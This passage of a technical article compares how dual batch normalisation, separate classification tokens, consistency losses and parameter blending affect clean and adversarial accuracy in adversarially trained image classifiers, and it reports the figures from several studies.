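They then tried to find how few separate parameters a network needs, using ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. With all parameters shared, it reached 82.4% clean accuracy and had no robustness. The next table shows the results when one component had separate clean and adversarial versions. Accuracies are in per cent, and "mode" is the version in use.

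| Separate component | Extra parameters | Clean accuracy, clean mode | Clean accuracy, robust mode | Robust accuracy, robust mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 591,000 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| Position embedding | 151,000 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 50.0 |
| LN scales and offsets | 38,000 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| Classification token | 768 | 83.6 | 77.7 | 49.9 |

The classification token is a learned vector that the transformer processes alongside the image patches. In this network the final classifier does not use it directly, so the token can only affect the result by influencing how the network processes the patches. Changing just the token's 768 numbers switched the network between no robustness and about 50% robust accuracy. A network trained only on adversarial images reached 56.2% robust accuracy, but only 76.9% clean accuracy.

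This robustness also held under stronger attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the network with a weight of 0.4 on the clean loss instead of 0.5, which improved both modes. Robust accuracy was 52.2% under 40-step PGD and 49.6% under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack.

The transformer results show that the separate parameters do not have to be in a normalisation layer. Dual BN may work mainly because batch normalisation layers are a convenient place to put them.

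### The disagreement over group normalisation

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* reported that ordinary group normalisation, with one shared scale and offset, was as robust as dual BN. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it failed, and Zhang and colleagues obtained a result in between. The next table compares the three experiments.

| | *Intriguing properties* | Rebuffi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
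|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Network | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Goal of the test attack | One random wrong class | Any wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Steps in the training attack | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy, shared group normalisation | 39.0% | Close to zero | 14.5% |
| Robust accuracy with separate parameters | 38.3% (dual BN) | Over 34% (dual BN) | 18.3% (group normalisation) |

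Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the goal of the attack. An attack that must produce one particular class out of 1,000 is much easier to resist than one that can produce any wrong class. On this view, the ResNet-152 with group normalisation had a weakness that the weaker attack did not expose.

This is plausible, but it may not be the whole explanation, because shared group normalisation does not always fail completely under a strong attack that succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class. Zhang's network with shared group normalisation kept 14.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an attack of this kind.

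Shared BN lost most of its robustness on ImageNet when the training attack had fewer steps. If group normalisation is similarly sensitive to the number of steps, the two-step training attack could also explain the collapse in Rebuffi's experiment. The networks also differed in depth, and Rebuffi's version combined group normalisation with standardised weights and altered the training images much more heavily. Attacking the original ResNet-152 with AutoAttack would test Rebuffi's explanation directly. Retraining the ResNet-50 against a 30-step attack would test whether the short training attack caused the collapse.

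Zhang's figures for other networks, all at 16/255, help show how much depends on the statistics. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| | One scale and offset | Separate scales and offsets, adversarial set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, group normalisation | 81.9 / 14.5 | 70.3 / 18.3 |
| ResNet, layer normalisation | 75.1 / 11.8 | 62.6 / 16.9 |
| ResNet, instance normalisation | 92.6 / 1.2 | 52.3 / 16.1 |
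| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 92.2 / 1.8 | 58.0 / 12.4 |

(For the transformer, the labels of the two sets appear to be reversed in the original, so the table here gives the set that was robust.)

Separate parameters improved robustness in every case. But ResNets with shared group or layer normalisation did far better than those with shared BN (0.5%), and about as well as those with BN and separate statistics (10.6%). In these networks, keeping clean and adversarial images out of each other's statistics therefore seems to give partial protection. This was not enough with instance normalisation or in the transformer, which also don't pool statistics across images.

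### Separate layers for different augmentations

In a related experiment, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) found that separating either part works equally well. Their paper, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, used one set of BN layers for images with simple alterations, such as small shifts and mirror reflections, and another for images with complex alterations from AutoAugment. Within each group, clean images and their adversarial copies shared the same layers.

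They tested a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, using GAMA, an attack whose results were within about half a point of AutoAttack's in their other tests on this dataset. Robust accuracy was 57.2% when the statistics and the scale and offset were all separate, 56.9% when only the statistics were separate, 57.0% when only the scale and offset were separate, and 53.9% with shared BN. Clean accuracy was about 89% in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues also found that separating either part was nearly sufficient at this budget.

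This experiment also suggests that small differences in statistics can matter. The two sets of means and variances were similar in most layers, while the scales and offsets differed more, especially near the input. Yet when Addepalli and colleagues took the network with separate statistics only and tested it with the statistics for complex alterations, robust accuracy fell from 56.9% to 45.4% and clean accuracy from 88.6% to 78.7%. They compared the sets using cosine similarity, which ignores size and so may have hidden some of the difference. It would still be 1 if every mean in one set were twice its counterpart in the other.

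### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the two-domain hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis. Hybrid training requires one network to be both accurate on clean images and robust, and these goals need different functions. On this account, dual BN helps because its two sets of scales and offsets let the shared filters serve both tasks. If this is right, separate parameters elsewhere in the network should also help, as should anything that reduces the conflict between the tasks.

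A test of the first prediction used shared BN but gave the network two final linear layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. At 16/255, accuracy with the adversarial output layer was 60.7% on clean images and 16.5% under AutoAttack. With the clean output layer, it was 91.4% and 1.3%. This reproduces most of the effect of dual BN without separating the normalisation layers, though robust accuracy was 6 points lower than with dual BN. Rebuffi's transformer, which has separate tokens and embeddings, supports the same prediction.

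For the second prediction, they kept a single network with shared BN and added a term to the loss that penalises differences between its predictions for a clean image and its adversarial copy. The term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero only when the two sets are equal. If $p$ is (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is 0.23 when $q$ is (0.6, 0.4) and 1.76 when $q$ is (0.1, 0.9).

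The extra term raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%, slightly above dual BN's 22.5%. Clean accuracy was 68.9%, 7 points higher than with dual BN's adversarial layers. The network still normalised clean and adversarial images with mixed statistics, so mixed statistics alone do not prevent robustness. This is consistent with Waseda's networks with shared BN, which were also robust and had a comparable loss term.

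The same pattern appeared in the experiments on augmentation. Addepalli and colleagues penalised differences between a network's predictions for differently altered versions of the same image. Removing this penalty lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 43.6% to 4.2% with shared BN, but only from 51.8% to 51.7% with separate layers.

But matching the outputs did not work everywhere. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* tested adversarial logit pairing, which encourages a network to give similar class scores to a clean image and its adversarial copy. On the ImageNet ResNet-152 with shared BN, it raised robust accuracy only from 20.9% to 23.0%, compared with 38.3% for dual BN. With a ten-step training attack, it made practically no difference. The strength of the penalty, its exact form or the dataset might explain this, and testing Zhang's KL term on ImageNet would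 help to show which.

The two-task hypothesis is also rather imprecise. It explains why separate parameters help, but separate statistics, which are not trained parameters, helped nearly as much at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results, noting that different statistics also make the network compute a different function for each kind of image. This reading makes the hypothesis compatible with almost any successful separation, and so harder to refute. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why 768 extra parameters make such a difference.

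### Removing normalisation altogether

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* builds on the argument about mixed statistics. Its method, NoFrost, removes every BN layer, so there are no statistics to mix. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 74.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, only 2 points lower than after ordinary training.

If mixed statistics cause the robustness problem, removing BN should solve it, but if the conflict is between tasks, a network that shares all its parameters should still have difficulty. Rebuffi and colleagues note that NoFrost is less robust against stronger attacks. On ImageNet, shared BN also produced high clean accuracy with robustness that weakened under stronger attacks, so this result favours the two-task hypothesis. It is not decisive, because removing BN also affects training in other ways.

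### Blending the two sets of parameters

If only a few parameters separate the clean mode from the robust mode, an engineer can average them instead of choosing between them. Rebuffi and colleagues call the result an adversarial model soup. With $\phi_c$ and $\phi_a$ as the clean and adversarial parameters, the network uses

$$\phi = b\,\phi_c + (1-b)\,\phi_a ,$$

where $b$ runs from 0 (robust mode) to 1 (clean mode). Increasing $b$ raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy gradually. For the transformer with two classification tokens, clean accuracy was 78.3% at $b=0$, 81.5% at $b=0.5$ and 83.8% at $b=1$.

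The method depends on the two modes sharing their other weights. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged all the weights of two transformers, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones, clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

Blending the two modes is a compromise for a system that cannot tell which images an attacker has altered, but it does not give the full accuracy of both. Averaging the modes' predictions gave a better compromise than averaging their parameters, but required twice as much computation.

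Blending itself added little on other kinds of unfamiliar image. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The best blend, at $b=0.9$, scored 61.23%, against 61.18% for the clean mode alone and 55.84% for a transformer trained only on clean images. Nearly all the improvement came from training on both kinds of image with separate tokens. This transformer contains no BN, yet its clean mode classified 69.9% of ImageNet-C images correctly, against 64.5% after ordinary training.
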